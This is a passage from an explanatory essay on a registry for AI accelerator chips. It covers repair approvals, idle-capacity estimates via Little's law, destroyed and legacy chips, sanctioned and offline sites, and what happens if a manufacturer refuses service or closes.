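With the other default, the registry would issue a provisional binding as soon as B passed the certificate check. The module would run at full speed while the registry checked the remaining signatures. If the registry missed its deadline, the binding would become final, though an auditor could still question it later. If the owner failed to supply a signature within, say, two weeks, the registry would flag the record. The chip would keep running, but the owner would have to explain the missing signature before getting another export license.

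The case for stopping the chip is strongest at a site where the owner is the suspected smuggler and inspectors can't get in, because a flag on a record does little to deter someone who never plans to apply for another license. But a government that distrusts an owner that much can refuse to license the chips in the first place, which is simpler than building a lock into everyone else's chips.

### What a two-day approval would cost

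The cost of keeping modules off is easy to estimate. On average, the number of modules waiting for approval is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one waits. Mathematicians call this Little's law:

*L* = *λW*

Here *λ* is the arrival rate and *W* is the average wait. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators that replaces 9 percent of them a year sends the registry

*λ* = 100,000 × 0.09 ÷ 365 ≈ 25 modules a day

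If approval takes two days, *L* = 25 × 2 = 50, so about 50 modules are idle at any time. That is only 0.05 percent of the fleet, and an owner might accept it.

The loss could be much larger if one missing module holds up others. Some AI racks link 72 accelerators that work as a single unit, and a job that needs all 72 can't run on 71. *Morphlux* (2025), a paper on connecting accelerators, calls the extent of the disruption from one failed chip its "blast radius". When a chip fails in one of Google's AI supercomputers, a job that spans several racks moves off the entire affected rack. *Morphlux* notes that such moves are expensive and that an operator may not have enough spare servers for every interrupted job.

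If each of the 50 waiting modules kept a separate rack of 72 accelerators out of service, 3,600 accelerators would be idle, or 3.6 percent of the fleet.

A five-minute approval almost eliminates the problem. Five minutes is 5/1,440 of a day, so the average number of modules waiting would be *L* = 25 × 5/1,440 ≈ 0.09. Even if every wait held up a full rack, only about six accelerators would be idle on average.

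| Approval time | Modules waiting on average | Accelerators idle if each holds up a separate rack |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 0.09 | 6 |
| Two days | 50 | 3,600 |
| Three days | 75 | 5,400 |

The three-day row shows how the EU's time limit for phone-pairing software would affect a data center. The effect would be worse over a weekend because the EU counts only working days.

These figures are probably too high for most fleets. The 9 percent comes from Meta's count of GPU faults during a short training run, and some faults don't need a new module. If only half of them did, every number in the table would halve. Two modules might also fail in the same rack, and many jobs can run on fewer accelerators. But the formula gives only averages. If a power surge destroyed 300 modules in one night, the requests would overwhelm an office that approves them by hand, though software could handle them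 easily.

An owner can avoid even a five-minute wait by enrolling spare modules in advance. When a spare arrived at the warehouse, the registry would check its certificate and its release. After a failure, the technician would only have to report which spare had gone into which server. A two-week supply for this fleet would be about 350 enrolled spares.

With the recommended default, none of these modules would be idle. If approval took two days, about 50 modules would be running on provisional bindings at any time, which is a small number for auditors to watch.

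### A chip on a new board

A GPU keeps its identity key when a workshop moves it to another board, so it doesn't need a new record. Creating one would leave the registry with two records for the same chip.

The owner and the repairer would instead sign a statement with the old and new serial numbers, and the GPU would sign a random number to prove it was the same chip. The registry would then update the board number in the existing record. It should keep the old number with its dates, since someone may later repair the damaged board and fit a different GPU to it.

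### A destroyed chip

A crushed GPU can't sign anything, so the registry has to rely on people to confirm that it was destroyed. The recycler could sign a statement that includes the GPU's serial number and a photograph of the remains, and auditors could visit a sample of recyclers. The registry would then permanently retire the GPU's identity.

The registry should be slow to retire a chip that has merely failed. Workshops in China routinely repair GPUs that their owners might otherwise have written off, and nobody can put a new identity key into an old GPU. Retiring every failed chip would push repairable ones off the legal market and make them attractive to buyers who don't care about records. A failed chip's record should stay suspended until the chip works again or is destroyed.

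If a GPU reported as destroyed later answers a challenge, the report was false or mistaken. The registry should refuse to enroll the GPU and alert an auditor. If the report was an honest mistake, the registry would have to correct it formally and keep the original entry visible, so that no owner or repairer could reactivate a retired chip alone.

### A sanctioned site

If a repair request comes from a site where the accelerators aren't allowed to be, the registry should refuse the binding, keep the chip's identity and reported location, and notify the export authorities. If it deleted those details, auditors would lose the most useful evidence they are likely to get.

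The registry should check the site when the owner first reports the fault, before a repairer starts work. Helping a sanctioned customer may be illegal, and an independent repairer can't easily keep up with every country's sanctions lists. Refusing early would protect the repairer and help enforce the rules.

Some refusals will be mistakes, because companies have similar names and move equipment between branches. IETF's *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, an internet standard for connecting new equipment to a network, warns of a similar error. A manufacturer might mistake a global company's equipment for grey-market goods, meaning products bought in one market for use in another. The owner should therefore get an appeal with a deadline and, unless it would compromise an investigation, a reason for the refusal.

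### An offline site

Some AI developers keep their most sensitive servers off the internet to protect them from hackers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that governance mechanisms should accommodate such sites when possible, but that this won't always work.

Enrolling spares in advance would solve most of the problem. The registry could sign bindings for, say, 20 named modules at one site and give each binding an expiry date. Technicians would install the modules as needed, record each swap in a signed local log, and carry a copy of the log out of the building once a month. Until each copy reached the registry, its records would be slightly out of date, so a visiting auditor would have to compare the servers with the local log.

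The IETF standard uses a similar method to prepare for outages. A device normally joins a network with a voucher, a short-lived approval signed by a service that the manufacturer authorizes. Owners can also request long-lived vouchers and store them for emergencies. The IETF warns that a former owner could use one to regain control of a device after selling it. It recommends logging every long-lived voucher, so that the buyer can see which ones exist, and signing them with a separate, better-protected key. A chip registry should do both, and cancel any unused bindings when a module is sold.

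### Older chips

Some accelerators can't prove their identity to the registry. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that owners can't add location mechanisms to existing chips unless the chips already have certain firmware, so many types will remain hard to track for as long as they last. An owner could also combine older, unregistered chips with registered ones to exceed a limit on computing power without the regulator knowing.

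*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Owners could then return some of the chips for retrofitting. When an older chip is repaired, a registry would have to accept a serial number and a photograph instead of a signature from the chip, and mark the record as weaker. Auditors could check those records more often. Refusing to enroll older chips would increase the number of untracked chips.

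### A manufacturer that refuses or closes

The IETF standard openly describes the power it gives manufacturers. A manufacturer might refuse to issue a voucher because it believes the device is stolen, but also because it disapproves of a resale, has stopped supporting the product, or hasn't received a yearly support payment. A false theft report could also lead to a refusal. If the device then lost its settings when a technician replaced a damaged component on its main board, it couldn't rejoin a network.

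A chip registry can avoid most of this by checking certificates itself. It needs the manufacturer's public root certificate and a current list of revoked identities, but not the manufacturer's permission for each repair. The manufacturer could still block a chip by revoking its certificate, so the rules should allow this only for theft, a compromised key and similar security problems. An unpaid support bill shouldn't be grounds for revocation, and the owner should be able to appeal to the neutral body.

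If the manufacturer closes, the chips can still prove their identities, because checking a certificate takes only public information. Firmware is harder to verify, because someone would eventually have to sign new reference values.

The IETF expects manufacturers to deposit the necessary private keys with a third party as part of their service agreements, as software companies have long done with source code. A chip maker could do the same with the key that signs reference values. It shouldn't deposit the key that certifies new chips, since anyone who stole it could create convincing identities for chips that don't exist. The manufacturer can safely destroy that key when it closes, because it will make no more chips.

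A fused identity won't be useful forever. The IETF expects aging cryptography to limit the life of stored equipment more than lost keys do. A firmware update can add a new signature method to a chip, but it can't change the secret that the factory burned into the silicon. If that secret becomes unsafe, the registry will have to use serial numbers and inspections instead to identify chips that still work.
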